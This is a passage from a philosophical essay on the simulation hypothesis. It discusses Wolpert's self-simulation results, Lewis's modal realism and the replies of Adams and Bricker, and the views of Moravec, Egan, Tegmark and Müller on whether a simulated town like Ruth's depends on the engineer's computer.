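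Wolpert's own examples show that the lemma doesn't guarantee even two simulated copies of you, although he writes as if self-simulation would give you an infinite series of them, each running a computer that contains the next. In one example, the computer records the state of its surroundings at the start and then only counts until time Δt, so its own state at that moment is easy to describe. It then works out what happened to the surroundings in the meantime, adds a description of itself, and has the state of the whole universe at Δt. If the engineer's computer did this between noon and three, there might be a simulated engineer who lives through the afternoon, but the simulated engineer's computer would only be counting, so it wouldn't contain another engineer.

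Wolpert regards this as a mild form of "cheating" and gives another example in which the computer keeps working the whole time. Even then, the computer uses what is already on its tape as the record of its own past and never has to simulate itself computing. A universe can therefore satisfy the lemma without containing any simulated person who runs a simulation.

### Ties instead of a ranking

Wolpert next shows that simulation is transitive. If V can simulate V′, and V′ can simulate V″, then V can simulate V″. For example, the engineer could simulate the village by simulating Ruth's town with the town's computer running a program that simulates the village.

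He then draws a graph in which each universe is a point, with an arrow from each universe to any it can simulate. If we include only universes that can simulate themselves, the arrows form a preorder. This means that every universe has an arrow to itself, and that if A can simulate B and B can simulate C, then A can simulate C. "Is at least as tall as" is a preorder on people. It allows ties, since two people of the same height are each at least as tall as the other. People usually picture simulation as a relation like "is taller than", which doesn't allow ties.

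Universes that satisfy both theses are all tied. Each contains a computer that can run anything computable, and each has a computable future, so each can simulate all the others. The ranking reappears when we include universes that fail one of the theses:

| | Its computer can do whatever a Turing machine can | Its computer can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Its future is computable** | Can simulate every computable universe, and every universe in this column can simulate it | Can simulate simpler universes at most, but every universe in the first column can simulate it |
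| **Its future isn't computable** | Can simulate every computable universe, but no computable universe can simulate it | Can simulate simpler universes at most, and no computable universe can simulate it |

The bottom row follows from the definition. If a computable universe could simulate one whose future isn't computable, a Turing machine could compute that future by working out what the simulating universe does, which is a contradiction. Wolpert says that his analysis doesn't apply to universes with computers more powerful than Turing machines. If the engineer lives in one of those, Ruth's universe could never simulate it, and the engineer's universe would rank higher.

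Popular accounts have overstated the result. If some universe can simulate ours, we could simulate it in return only if it were computable and ours contained a universal computer, and neither follows from its being able to simulate us. Yet according to Mapping Ignorance's *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it* (2026), nothing prevents ours from simulating it in return. Being able to simulate each other also doesn't make two universes mathematically indistinguishable, though the article suggests that they become so under certain assumptions. Two universes with completely different laws can simulate each other, just as a PC and a Mac can each run software that imitates the other.

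We also can't expect to work out the whole graph. Wolpert uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every universe, whether it can simulate itself. He infers that we can never rule out that our universe is simulating itself accurately now but will stop doing so at some future time. This inference goes too far, because the lack of a general method doesn't prevent us from settling a particular case, and Wolpert's own lemma settles it for any universe that satisfies both theses in the strict form. *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022), which also uses Turing machines to formalise the simulation hypothesis, has a similar gap in its conjecture that the problem of proving that our universe is a simulation is undecidable.

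### Do lower levels have to be weaker?

In *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis*, the Santa Fe Institute announced Wolpert's paper as showing that several long-standing claims about simulations do not hold, including the claim that each level must be weaker than the one above it. Critics had already pointed out that the levels might weaken by smaller and smaller amounts and never become too weak to simulate another level. Wolpert says this point no longer matters, because a universe that can simulate itself is a counterexample to the claim.

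He is right if "weaker" means able to compute fewer things. A universal computer simulated by another universal computer can still compute everything computable. But people who call simulated universes weaker usually mean that they have less time, memory and energy, and in that sense the claim is true. If each level needs ten steps to simulate one step of the next, and the base universe lasts for a billion steps, the ninth level down gets a single step. The inhabitants of a lower level wouldn't notice that they were running slowly, but their universe would stop early.

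*The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) uses Kleene's idea to design a set of coloured tiles that simulates itself. When you lay the tiles so that their edges match, large square blocks of them fit together by the same rules as single tiles, as do blocks of blocks, and so on. The rules don't get poorer from one level to the next, but the blocks take more and more tiles. If a block is 100 tiles wide, it contains 10,000 tiles, and a block of blocks contains 100 million. The levels can therefore continue forever only on an infinite floor.

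To account for such overhead, Wolpert suggests drawing an arrow only if the simulation is fast enough, for instance if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the time it simulates. On this stricter graph, two universes that could simulate each other might no longer rank equally. *Limits to Computational Acceleration* reports a widely held conjecture that quantum systems can efficiently compute some things that Turing machines can't compute efficiently. If the conjecture is true, a universe with quantum computers could quickly simulate one without them, but not the other way round.

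He also considers graphs in which every simulation takes longer than the time it simulates. Such a graph can't contain a closed loop, he says, but it can "spiral". If you follow the arrows, you may reach a universe that looks exactly like the one you started from, except that time runs at a different speed. Taking speed into account therefore gives an order to universes that would otherwise be tied.

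In our own universe, physical limits may matter more than anything in the theory of computation. According to Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that a universe like ours can't simulate a similar one, partly because of the equivalence of information and energy. The article replies that this doesn't address the basic premise of Bostrom's argument. It still bears on the question of levels, because if Vazza is right, anyone who simulates our universe in full must live in a universe unlike ours, probably one with far more computing resources.

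Wolpert's assumptions may also fail. A computer with a fixed amount of memory has fewer possible states than the universe containing it, so it can't have a separate record for each state the universe might be in. He avoids this problem by letting the memory grow without limit, but acknowledges that cosmology may not allow it. If it doesn't, the reverse thesis would fail, although an approximate version of his results might hold.

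He also assumes that the universe is deterministic. Adding a tape of random symbols accounts for chance, but he leaves open a problem raised by quantum mechanics. By the no-cloning theorem, no process can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, yet a self-simulating computer has to begin by copying the state of its surroundings into its memory.

### Being able to simulate and actually simulating

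Even if all the assumptions hold and the engineer's universe and Ruth's can each simulate the other, it doesn't follow that each *is* simulating the other. Two acrobats may each be strong enough to carry the other on their shoulders, but they can't both do it at once. Wolpert's arrows represent what a universe's computer could do if somebody set it up in the right way, not which programs anyone has set up.

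For simplicity, Wolpert uses "universe" for any suitable part of a universe, so two regions of the same cosmos can count as two universes. An office with a computer could be one, and the office across the street another. If both computers were powerful enough, each office could simulate the other, but that would not mean the offices depend on each other for their existence.

The engineer's universe is more fundamental than Ruth's because of what the chips in the office are doing now. If Ruth's town could simulate the engineer's office but isn't doing so, nothing in the town grounds anything in the office. The two universes can therefore tie in Wolpert's graph even though Ruth's depends on the engineer's and not vice versa.

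The hierarchy would be in doubt only if both simulations were running. Suppose that people in Ruth's town run a program that works out, step by step, the history of the engineer's universe. The engineer's chips ground the town, and the town's computer grounds a universe exactly like the engineer's. If that universe is the engineer's, then the engineer's universe helps to ground itself, which Schaffer's rules for grounding forbid. If it is only a copy, there is no circle. The order is engineer, Ruth, copy of the engineer, copy of Ruth, and so on, with the original engineer still at the top. So Wolpert's mathematics is a problem for the hierarchy only if an exact copy of a universe is the same universe.

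### One engineer or two?

Wolpert says that if you ran a self-simulation, all the instances of you would be you, and asking which was the real one would be meaningless. In the abstract he writes that there would be "two identical instances of us", both "equally 'real'".

None of the proofs shows that simulated and simulating universes are equally real. Wolpert says he makes "no distinction" between real universes and ones that are "only simulations". That is reasonable for a mathematician, since the theorems don't depend on the distinction. But because he assumes equal reality from the start, the theorems can't provide evidence for it. A fictionalist could accept every lemma and still hold that the computer outputs a very accurate description of the engineer.

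His argument for identity is that you could not find out by experiment which of the two you are, because both would see the same things and get the same results. This is a good reason to think the engineer can't know from their own experience whether they are at the desk or in the machine. It also makes it hard to say how many instances of us to count when estimating the probability that we are simulated. But it doesn't show that the two are one person, since identical twins who woke in identical rooms might also be unable to work out which twin they were.

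An observer could also tell the engineer and the copy apart. As Wolpert notes, the copy runs behind the engineer. If the engineer switches the computer off and goes home, the copy has no further experiences. Nobody can both go home and not go home on the same evening, so there must be two of them. Wolpert says that he means identity in a "non-Leibnizian, empirically meaningful sense", but by Leibniz's principle, identical things have all the same properties. A relation that doesn't meet this condition may be a very close similarity, but it isn't the kind of identity that would turn the chain of universes into a circle.

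A defender of Wolpert could say that "the engineer" names a pattern, like a novel, and that both instances are the engineer just as two printed copies are the same novel. This is consistent, but the chips ground one particular instance of the pattern, not the pattern itself, just as a printing press produces a particular copy of a novel. One instance still depends on the other, and not the reverse.

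Wolpert also imagines a case in which the two versions have the same history until they "split", because the simulation is accurate only up to a certain moment. Perhaps two people could share an early life, as two roads can share a stretch before a fork. But the engineer and the copy have never shared any part of a life, since one has been at the desk and the other in the machine from the beginning.

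People in the simulating universe can also lose the advantage in knowledge that they have in the usual picture. With fully homomorphic encryption, a computer can work on scrambled data and produce a result that is correct once someone unscrambles it with a secret key. If the engineer ran Ruth's town this way and lost the key, the contents of the memory would look like random noise. The engineer could read them only by using an enormous amount of computing power, while Ruth would notice nothing strange.

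### No base level

An endless series of simulations, like a circle, would have no base universe. The engineer might live in a simulation run by somebody who also lives in a simulation, and so on without end. Wolpert's lemmas don't rule this out, because each universe only has to be able to simulate the one below it. If each level takes ten steps for every step of the level below, one step in Ruth's town takes ten in the engineer's universe and a hundred in the one above that. For each step in Ruth's town, every universe takes a finite number of steps, but that number grows without limit at higher levels.

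Schaffer's later view, that every chain of grounding ends in something fundamental, rules out such a series. The usual reason for this view is that a derivative thing gets its being only from something else, so if everything were derivative, being would have no source. Similarly, the people in a village couldn't all have money borrowed from their neighbours if nobody had ever earned or printed any. The comparison isn't conclusive, because lending only moves existing money around, and it isn't clear that grounding passes along a fixed stock of reality in the same way. Schaffer had argued earlier that we have no good evidence that nature has a fundamental level. Physicists have kept finding smaller parts inside the parts they knew about, and they might go on doing so for ever.

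In an endless series, Ruth's universe and the engineer's would both be simulated, so neither would be fundamental. But the engineer's universe would still ground Ruth's, and hers wouldn't ground the engineer's, just as seven is larger than five even though there is no largest whole number.

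## Are all possible worlds as real as the actual one?

David Lewis believed in a vast number of universes, none of which runs, contains or causes any of the others. *On the Plurality of Worlds* (Lewis 1986) gives the full defence of this view, called modal realism. In some of these universes, flesh-and-blood donkeys talk. In others, somebody very like you turned down the job you took, and that person gets as tired at work as you do. Ruth's universe ranks below the engineer's because the engineer's chips ground it, but nothing like that could rank Lewis's universes.

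### What a world is

Lewis counts two things as parts of the same world if and only if every part of one is at some distance, in space or time, from every part of the other. The distance can be any size, so you share a world with Napoleon and with the furthest galaxy. A world is a whole whose parts are all related in this way to one another and to nothing else, so you could not leave your world by travelling, however far you went. Bricker (2014), in *David Lewis*, a guide to the book, adds that on Lewis's account of causation nothing in one world can affect anything in another.

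This definition rules out something that seems possible, that our cosmos might have included a second region of space and time unconnected to the first. Lewis has to deny this possibility because the two regions would be two worlds by his definition. *Island Universes* (2013) traces the problem to the question of where one world stops and another begins, which any believer in many worlds has to answer.

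Lewis wanted worlds because they explain what "possibly" and "necessarily" mean:

$$\text{necessarily } p \iff p \text{ is true at every world}$$

$$\text{possibly } p \iff p \text{ is true at some world}$$

"There could be blue swans" means that some world contains blue swans. The analysis also explains why anything impossible is necessarily not so. If no world has a round square, every world lacks one. Statements about particular people need an extra step, since each person is in only one world. On this view, George W. Bush might have been a plumber because some other world contains a plumber who resembles him closely enough in the ways that matter. Lewis calls that plumber Bush's counterpart.

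There have to be enough worlds to cover everything that could happen. Lewis's main principle is that anything can exist alongside anything else, or without it. If there could be a unicorn and there could be a dragon, some world contains duplicates of both side by side. Since there are talking heads attached to bodies, some world contains a talking head with no body.

Lewis defines a world using only distances, parts and logic, so he can explain possibility without presupposing it. He thought this was a large gain, because possibility is mysterious if nothing explains it. For example, you can observe that Bush is human, but you can't observe that he *has* to be. Lewis argued that we have some reason to believe in the other worlds because they are so useful in philosophy, as sets are in mathematics.

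It is doubtful that usefulness is evidence of truth. Scientists do prefer simple and unified theories, but their theories usually also make predictions that could fail, and no observation could count against a world that is cut off from ours. Bricker believes in the other worlds but rejects this reason, which he compares to wishful thinking in *Absolute Actuality and the Plurality of Worlds* (2006). His own reason is that thinking about something is a relation between the thinker and that thing, so both must exist. If you think about a solid gold dodecahedron and there isn't one anywhere in our world, there must be one in another. But people also seem to think about round squares, and Bricker says there is nothing they are thinking about, which someone could also say about the dodecahedron.

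### "Actual" as a word like "here"

According to Lewis, if all these worlds exist, ours is special only because we are in it. He argued for this in *Anselm and Actuality* (1970), where he was looking for the flaw in Anselm's argument that God must exist. One version of that argument relies on the actual world being a fitting home for the greatest possible being. Lewis replied that "actual" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who says it, where or when. "Here" refers to the speaker's place, "now" to the time of speaking, and "actual" to the speaker's world.

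Lewis's main argument is about how we know that we are actual. Suppose actuality were a special property that our world had and the others lacked. People in the other worlds would be just as sure as we are that they had it, and they would have the same kind of evidence. In his words, "some unactualized dollars buy no less (unactualized) bread". So we couldn't rule out that we were merely possible people who wrongly believed themselves actual. But nobody seriously doubts that they are actual. If "actual" means "in this world", this certainty is easy to explain, because "I am actual" is true whenever anyone says it, just like "I am here".

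Lewis's theory doesn't imply that all worlds are actual. Every moment is "now" for the people living in it, but "All times are now" is never true, and neither is "All worlds are actual". In a footnote, Lewis presumes that "real" is indexical in the same way as "actual". If so, nobody can truly say that all worlds are equally real, even though his theory is the usual example of that claim. He does hold that all worlds exist and are of the same basic kind.

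### Three objections and Lewis's replies

When Lewis first proposed modal realism, other philosophers responded with what he called the incredulous stare. He accepted that the theory departs badly from common sense and that this counts seriously against it. But he thought the objection would be decisive only if a less surprising theory could serve the same purposes, and he spent much of his book arguing that none can.

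Another objection is that modal realism makes morality pointless. If you pull a drowning child out of a pond, someone like you in another world walks past one, and vice versa. The total good and evil across all worlds is the same either way, so what you do seems not to matter. Lewis concedes that this is a problem for a utilitarian who wants to maximise total happiness across all worlds. He replies that ordinary morality lets us care especially about our family, our friends and the rest of our own world, and that someone who causes evil is an evildoer whatever happens elsewhere.

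The second half of the reply makes morality sound like a matter of avoiding wrongdoing oneself. A simpler answer is that the child in this pond and the child in the other world are different people, so rescuing one does nothing for the other. If you have reason to save a particular child, you still have that reason when the total is fixed.

The third objection concerns induction, or expecting the future to resemble the past. Bread has always nourished us. But some of Lewis's worlds match ours exactly up to tonight, and in them bread poisons everyone tomorrow. The people there have the same evidence that we do, and they also expect bread to nourish them. *Possible Worlds* lists an inductive paradox among the faults of Lewis's theory. Lewis answers that anyone who admits that induction can fail already admits that bread might poison us tomorrow despite all our evidence. Saying that this possibility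 is a concrete world gives us no new evidence that we live in it.

A critic can press further. If other worlds are mere possibilities, nobody lives in them, but Lewis's worlds contain many people in our position. Perhaps we should ask what share of them will be poisoned by bread, as Bostrom asks what share of people are simulated. Bostrom's fraction is well defined because his numbers are finite. But there are infinitely many worlds where bread stays safe to eat and infinitely many where it doesn't, so the share is undefined unless we have a rule for weighting the worlds. Without such a rule, neither the critic nor Lewis can show whether most people in our position are deceived.

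### Adams on Kissinger and Mars

The philosopher Robert Adams thinks Lewis is wrong about what "actual" means. In *Theories of Actuality*, Adams (1974) says we don't believe that Henry Kissinger differs from the Wizard of Oz only in how he is related to us. We think the actual is more real than the merely possible, and that this doesn't depend on who is speaking. Our values seem to fit this view. The sorrows of a character in a novel may move us, but we don't think it bad that evils happen in a world that isn't actual.

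This shows that most people don't believe in Lewis's worlds, as Lewis knew. Anyone who did would think that the people in them really suffer, and would probably think this is bad even though no one can help them.

Adams's other objection is about prediction. He writes two statements: "Actually, men will land on Mars by 2100 A.D.", and the opposite prediction. Some possible worlds share our exact history up to that moment, and people reach Mars by 2100 in only some of them. It's natural to say that Adams and his act of writing are in all of these worlds, since we think the same act can have different sequels, just as an investment that made a profit could have made a loss. But then "the world in which I am writing this" doesn't pick out one world, and if "actually" means "in some world in which I am writing this", both predictions are true.

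Lewis can avoid this because he holds that each person and event belongs to just one world. The people writing the same words elsewhere are Adams's counterparts, and each refers to a different world. Adams grants that we *could* talk about people in this way, but doubts that we do when we make predictions. An investor who wonders what will happen thinks of one investment with two possible futures, not of two investments in two worlds, only one of which is the investor's own. That seems right about ordinary thought, and it counts against Lewis's account of what we mean, but it leaves open whether the worlds exist.

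Adams proposes that ours is the only concrete world. Other possible worlds are "world-stories", sets of propositions that could all be true together and that include one of every pair of contradictory propositions. The actual world is the one whose story is entirely true. On this view, being actual is an absolute property, and we can easily know that we have it. If you feel a pain, it is true that you feel a pain, so you feel it in the actual world. Your feeling a pain in some other world only means that its story includes the proposition that you feel a pain, and nobody in pain could mistake that for being in pain.

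This removes the sceptical worry, because there are no merely possible people who could be in our position. But Adams can't use possible worlds to explain possibility, which was Lewis's objection to theories of this type. World-stories are sets of propositions that *could* be true together, so they already depend on possibility. Adams also admits he has no settled account of what a proposition is.

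### Worlds that exist but aren't actual

Bricker agrees with Lewis about which worlds there are and with Adams about what actuality is. He holds that anything of the same basic kind as something actual is itself actual. So if Lewis were right that all the worlds are of one kind, they would all be actual, and we would simply live in a much larger reality than we thought. Facts about its distant parts wouldn't show what *might* have been. (Lewis agreed that if the other worlds were parts of actuality, "modal realism is kaput", but denied that they would be.) Bricker concludes that the other worlds exist but lack a property that ours has. You couldn't see or measure this difference, since a merely possible gold dodecahedron could match an actual one in every quality.

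Lewis had two arguments against this combination. The first is that actuality is contingent, since another world might have been the actual one, and what is contingent varies from world to world. Adams describes the same difficulty as a dilemma. Either each world is actual only in itself, which makes actuality relative, or one world is actual in all of them, in which case no other world could have been actual.

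Bricker answers by separating what is true *of* a world from what is true *at* it. Every book on a shelf could open with "This is a true story," even if only some of the books were non-fiction. In the same way, every world is actual according to itself, but only some worlds have the property of being actual. "It might have been actual" concerns what is true at a world, so it can hold of a world that isn't actual.

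Lewis's second argument is sceptical. In his 1986 book he says it would be "a remarkable bit of luck" if ours were the world with the special property, and asks how we could ever know that it was. This argument is in some tension with his reply about induction. Schwarz, in *Shrugging off Sceptical Alternatives*, suggests that Lewis could be unmoved by people in other worlds who reason as we do and get the laws of nature wrong, but points out that Lewis's case against absolute actuality also relies on deceived people.

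Bricker thinks there is a reason to treat our knowledge that we are actual differently from everyday knowledge. Someone with a broken arm can truly say "I know my arm is broken", because in everyday talk we ignore the possibility of being a brain in a vat. We couldn't defend our claim to know that we are actual by ignoring every merely possible world, because if ours were the only actual one, there would be no possibilities left to rule out and we would know everything. So Bricker accepts that he has to explain how we know that we are actual.

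Bricker starts by asking how you know that you aren't a set. He tries six proofs, such as that you have a location and a weight and sets don't, and finds a flaw in each. A baseball team, for example, seems to be wherever its players are, and perhaps the set of all your atoms is where you are and weighs what you weigh. Still, you do know that you aren't a set. He explains this by saying that "individual", the word for things that aren't sets, applies by its meaning to the speaker and to whatever is of the same basic kind as the speaker.

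He says the same about "actual". Part of its meaning is that I am actual and that anything of my basic kind is actual too. That is why nobody needs evidence for "I am actual". But the word can still refer to an absolute property. In the Twin Earth case, "water" also refers to different things for different speakers, yet being H<sub>2</sub>O isn't a relation to anybody. So Lewis can be right that the word is indexical even if actuality isn't relative, as he claims it is.

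The difficulty is that a merely possible woman could have the same evidence and concepts as an actual person, and also think "I am actual". On one version of the theory, there are two basic kinds of thing, and her word "actual" refers to her kind, so she is right. On the version Bricker prefers, actual things share a special property and merely possible things share nothing, so her word refers to nothing and she is deceived. Asked how he knows that he isn't in her position, Bricker replies that knowledge sometimes requires the right perspective as well as the right evidence, and that he has that perspective and she doesn't. He calls this "epistemic chauvinism", and doesn't claim that it would persuade anyone who doubts his premises.

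That is hard to accept, because she would say the same thing about him. On the version with two kinds, she isn't deceived, but then neither kind has a better claim to be the real one. Even on the version he prefers, Bricker finds no genuine content in saying that the property makes actual things "more real". His worlds differ in status but not in degree of being, whereas McDaniel's holes and cheeses do differ in degree of being.

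### Is Ruth's town another world?

If Ruth exists, Lewis's definition puts her and the engineer in the same world, not in two worlds that are each actual for the people in them. If Chalmers is right about space, the town has distances of its own, and no number of simulated metres leads from Ruth's yard to the office. Lewis allows relations suitably like distance to hold a world together, according to *David Lewis, On the Plurality of Worlds*. But a world also has to be cut off from everything else, and the town isn't. It runs on chips a few metres from the engineer's desk, and on Monday at two o'clock the engineer deleted a tree there.

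The engineer is therefore wrong to call Ruth merely possible, whether Bricker or Adams is right about actuality. Bricker counts anything connected to us by space, time or causes as actual. For Adams, if it is true that there is a postwoman in the computer, then she is in the actual world.

Lewis's argument from certainty doesn't carry over to simulation as it stands. It relies on the premises that people elsewhere have the same evidence we do, and that we are still certain we are actual. If we replace "actual" with "unsimulated", the first premise may still hold, since a conscious Ruth could have experiences just like ours. The second fails, because it isn't absurd to wonder whether you are in a simulation. Anyone who says "I am actual" is right, but Ruth would be wrong if she said "I am not in a simulation". "Unsimulated" is less like "here" than like "below sea level", which is true of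 only some places, and people in a windowless room could be wrong about whether it is true of theirs.

So Lewis's argument can't show that the difference between simulated and unsimulated people is only a matter of perspective. It does undermine one reason for ranking simulated people lower. Lewis says that we wrongly picture the actual world as "the one solid, vivid, energetic world" among many ghostly ones. The engineer may picture the office and the town that way, and say that the office is real because it is part of the world people live in and can touch. Ruth could say the same about her kitchen. To rank the town lower, the engineer needs a reason that stays true no matter who gives it. "The chips in the office run the town" is one, since Ruth would have to accept it if she knew the facts, but it only makes her world derivative.

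If "real" is indexical, as Lewis presumes, its reference depends on whether Ruth or the engineer is speaking, much as the reference of "tree" does on Chalmers's view. To call them equally real, we then have to use "real" in a sense that doesn't depend on the speaker, such as "existing".

Lewis's reply about morality lets us set aside the suffering in other worlds because we have no connection with the people there and cause nothing that happens to them. It doesn't excuse the engineer from caring about Ruth, because the engineer wrote the program that gives her the toothache.

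On Lewis's modal realism, if there could be an unsimulated town just like Ruth's, then there is one, in a world with no computer behind it. A woman there has a lemon tree and a toothache, and shutting down the engineer's computer would not affect her. But she is only Ruth's counterpart, so her survival would be no comfort to Ruth.

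## Would a simulated universe exist even if nobody ran the simulation?

The engineer's universe counts as more fundamental than Ruth's because the chips in the office ground her town, and Lewis's theory doesn't change that. But some writers hold that Ruth's town would exist even if nobody had built the computer. In their view, Ruth wouldn't depend on the engineer, because running a simulation lets you look at a universe that was already there, as a telescope lets you look at the moons of Jupiter.

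### A telescope for worlds

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, starts from the fact that a simulation can move to another machine without its inhabitants noticing, as Ruth's town did on Monday. Its numbers can be stored as charges on a chip or marks on a tape, in binary or in Roman numerals. He thinks all these processes simulate the same town because somebody could decode each of them into views of it. Some decodings would be hopelessly slow, but a better computer or some new mathematics might make them practical. Moravec therefore sees no way to limit which decodings count, and accepts every one that is mathematically possible.

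A decoding can be just a table that pairs each state of a process with a view of the town. With the right table, a wall clock simulates Ruth's morning: at 9:00 she sorts the letters, at 9:01 a dog barks, and so on. Even the clock is unnecessary, because you could read down the table at any speed. Moravec has removed the computer step by step, and the events in the town are still related to one another exactly as before. So he asks in what sense the town exists, and gives Plato's answer about numbers and shapes, that they exist whether or not anybody thinks about them. To Moravec, a simulated town is an enormously complicated thing of the same sort, and so is our world, which seems physical to us because we are in it.

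Moravec thinks a long enough table could account for changes the engineer makes, such as deleting a tree. It could have an entry for everything the engineer might do, much as some old teaching books sent readers to different pages depending on their answers. On this view, the engineer left Ruth's town unchanged on Monday and switched from looking at a town where the tree stayed to looking at one where it vanished at two o'clock.

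If Moravec is right, Ruth's world isn't derivative. He reverses the objection and gives physical existence "a derivative role". He also accepts that people who run sealed simulations of individuals in agony aren't necessarily more wicked than novelists who write unhappy characters, because the suffering already exists and the people running the simulations only observe it.

The step about decodings is the weak one. The clock fails Chalmers's test, as Putnam's stone does, because it would have ticked the same way if the dog had bitten Ruth. Using a decoding that takes less computation doesn't help it pass.

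In a mailing-list post, *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes*, Moravec (1999) argues that if robots can be conscious, all universes are equally real. That doesn't follow, because you can believe that a robot is conscious because of what its parts do to one another, and the parts of an abstract object don't do anything. Moravec could still be right that all universes are equally real, but he would need another argument.

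### Dust

Greg Egan had used much the same idea in his novel *Permutation City* (1994). Its character Paul Durham makes a software copy of himself and runs its mental states in the wrong order, and the copy notices nothing. In *The Dust Theory*, a set of questions and answers about the book, Egan admits that you almost certainly couldn't compute the copy's state ten seconds ahead without computing the states in between. You could, though, compute them first in some disguised form and then again in the usual one. He also admits that Durham's experiments prove nothing, because the copy's starting state already determines what it will say afterwards.

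The novel takes the idea further. If it makes no difference to the copy when and where its states occur, perhaps nothing has to bring them together. Suppose random events are scattered everywhere, like dust. Under some interpretation, they include every state of Ruth's morning, so she lives through it whether or not the computer runs. If the engineer deletes her, her next moment is somewhere else in the dust. Her town then depends on the dust rather than the engineer. The engineer's universe would be made of the same dust, so neither would be more fundamental than the other.

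Some readers of Egan's dust theory have objected that a series of states can't be anyone's experience unless each state causes the next. Egan replies that, according to the theory, causation is nothing more than correlations between states. Anyone who thinks causation involves more than that, as Chalmers's conditions for running a program suggest, can deny that the dust contains any lives.

Egan himself takes the theory "not very seriously", though he hasn't heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. He doubts it because our universe is so orderly. If the dust contains every arrangement that includes observers, he says, those where chaotic events surround the observers should outnumber those with uniform laws by billions to one. A typical observer might remember an ordinary morning and then see the post office dissolve. Our laws hold much more widely than we need them to, which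 he takes as strong evidence against the theory.

### All the structures there are

In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), the physicist Max Tegmark reaches a similar conclusion without any decoding or dust. He assumes only that reality exists independently of human beings. A complete description of it would have to make sense to aliens or computers that shared none of our concepts, so it couldn't rely on words like "particle", whose meaning we supply. Tegmark calls such words "baggage". Without them, all that is left is a collection of things with no features except the relations between them, which is what he means by a mathematical structure.

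One very small mathematical structure has two elements, 0 and 1, with the rules 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. "Even" and "odd" follow the same pattern under different labels: two evens make an even, an even and an odd make an odd, and two odds make an even. Tegmark says that structures which match like this are the same structure, so if the external world exactly matches some mathematical structure, it *is* that structure.

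That accounts for one universe. To account for the others, Tegmark takes up the physicist John Wheeler's question of why these equations, and not others, describe our universe. If only some mathematical structures existed physically, there would be an unexplained division in reality. Tegmark proposes that they all exist physically. On this hypothesis, nothing has to "breathe fire into the equations" and make a universe for them to describe, as Stephen Hawking put it, because every structure is already physically real.

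The hypothesis doesn't imply that everything imaginable exists. For example, without the human concepts attached to its words, "God created Adam and Eve" means only that there are three things, the first of which has some relation to the other two.

Tegmark argues that a computer doesn't have to work through a universe's history to simulate it. A mathematical structure doesn't change, and it contains a universe's whole history at once, as a videotape contains a whole film, so it would be enough to specify the universe. The specification could be short, since it need only include the laws and a simple starting state. Tegmark thinks a complete description of our universe, with all its quantum alternatives, would probably fit on a memory stick, with no processor needed. He finds it absurd that the stick's existence could affect whether the things it describes are real.

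The opening post in the forum thread *Does the simulation argument even need simulations?* gives a simpler example. A computer can print the Fibonacci sequence, but it is hard to see how printing the numbers makes them any more real than they were when somebody stated the rule.

On Tegmark's view, pausing, copying or unplugging the program happens in the engineer's universe and makes no difference to Ruth. It would also matter much less whether two universes actually simulate each other or merely could, as in Wolpert's lemmas. But someone who thinks Ruth's world is derivative can reply that Ruth is one particular run of the structure, not the structure itself, and that the run depends on the chips. Tegmark has to say that the run is nothing more than the structure, so his reply depends heavily on his claim that matching structures are identical.

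### Matching a structure and being one

*Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014) accepts that there is an external reality, and that it must have a description free of anything subjective. It concludes from this that the physical world *instantiates* a pure mathematical structure, but denies that the world therefore *is* one. A pair of shoes instantiates the number two, for instance, but you can't wear the number two. *Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"* (2009) similarly argues that external reality leads to Tegmark's view, that the world is a mathematical structure, only when combined with the radically reductionist claim that everything real reduces to mathematical entities.

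Tegmark considers the idea that the universe is made of stuff that mathematics describes perfectly but that also has other properties. He objects that these properties would have no observable effects, and says the idea would make Karl Popper, who thought scientific claims must be open to refutation, "turn in his grave". The objection is fair, but Tegmark's own evidence has a similar weakness. He predicts that physicists will keep finding mathematical regularities in nature, and they would find the same ones in a world that instantiated mathematics without being made of it.

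Ruth's toothache raises a further difficulty. If Chalmers is right that experience is something beyond structure, a purely mathematical Ruth could have all the right relations among her parts and still feel no ache, and running the program might be what produces the ache. Tegmark has to assume that experience, like matter, is mathematical.

### Selves without a world

In *Algorithmic idealism* (2025), Markus Müller, a physicist in Vienna, starts from the question of what will happen to you next, rather than from universes. The first of his two assumptions is that at any moment you are a "self state", a pattern that you could write as a string of 0s and 1s. It includes your memories and experiences, but not the craters on the far side of the Moon unless you have seen pictures of them. The pattern doesn't need a brain or a universe to exist in. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and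 Müller, 2026), in which the two argue opposite sides, puts this as "You are an unembedded pattern."

Müller's second assumption is that the chance of your becoming some other pattern next is whatever an ideal method of induction would predict from your present one. If your memories are of a lawful world, your next experience will probably fit them. He proves, for a simple version of the theory, that some selves will experience what looks like a stable external world even though the theory doesn't assume one. He calls this version preliminary, partly because it doesn't allow for forgetting.

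According to Müller, all self states exist as mathematical objects. Starting a simulation or giving birth creates physical conditions that represent a self state, not the self state itself, and so lets you share a world with it. The chances of what someone experiences next depend only on their self state, so shutting down a sealed simulation leaves its inhabitants essentially unaffected. Müller says such a simulation is more like a "movie" than a "zoo".

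Interfering with a simulation is different. Müller imagines that the operator of a simulation puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to the house of a simulated woman called Charlie, but leaves the pattern in her head alone. The chances of what she will experience next are therefore unchanged, and she will probably go on living in a world without the rabbit. Müller calls the astonished woman whom the operator now watches a "probabilistic changeling". She is as conscious as Charlie and has the same memories, but very few selves take that path. *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017) had already drawn this distinction between sealed simulations and those that somebody interferes with. By this reasoning, when Ruth got home on Monday she probably found her lemon tree where it had always been, and the woman who found bare soil was a changeling.

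So Ruth would depend very little on the engineer. She would depend on the engineer slightly, because one explanation of her pattern is that she lives in a computer in the engineer's universe. If the engineer shut the program down, that explanation would no longer support the prediction that her life will go on as usual. Müller says that in his simple version the effect would be unimaginably tiny.

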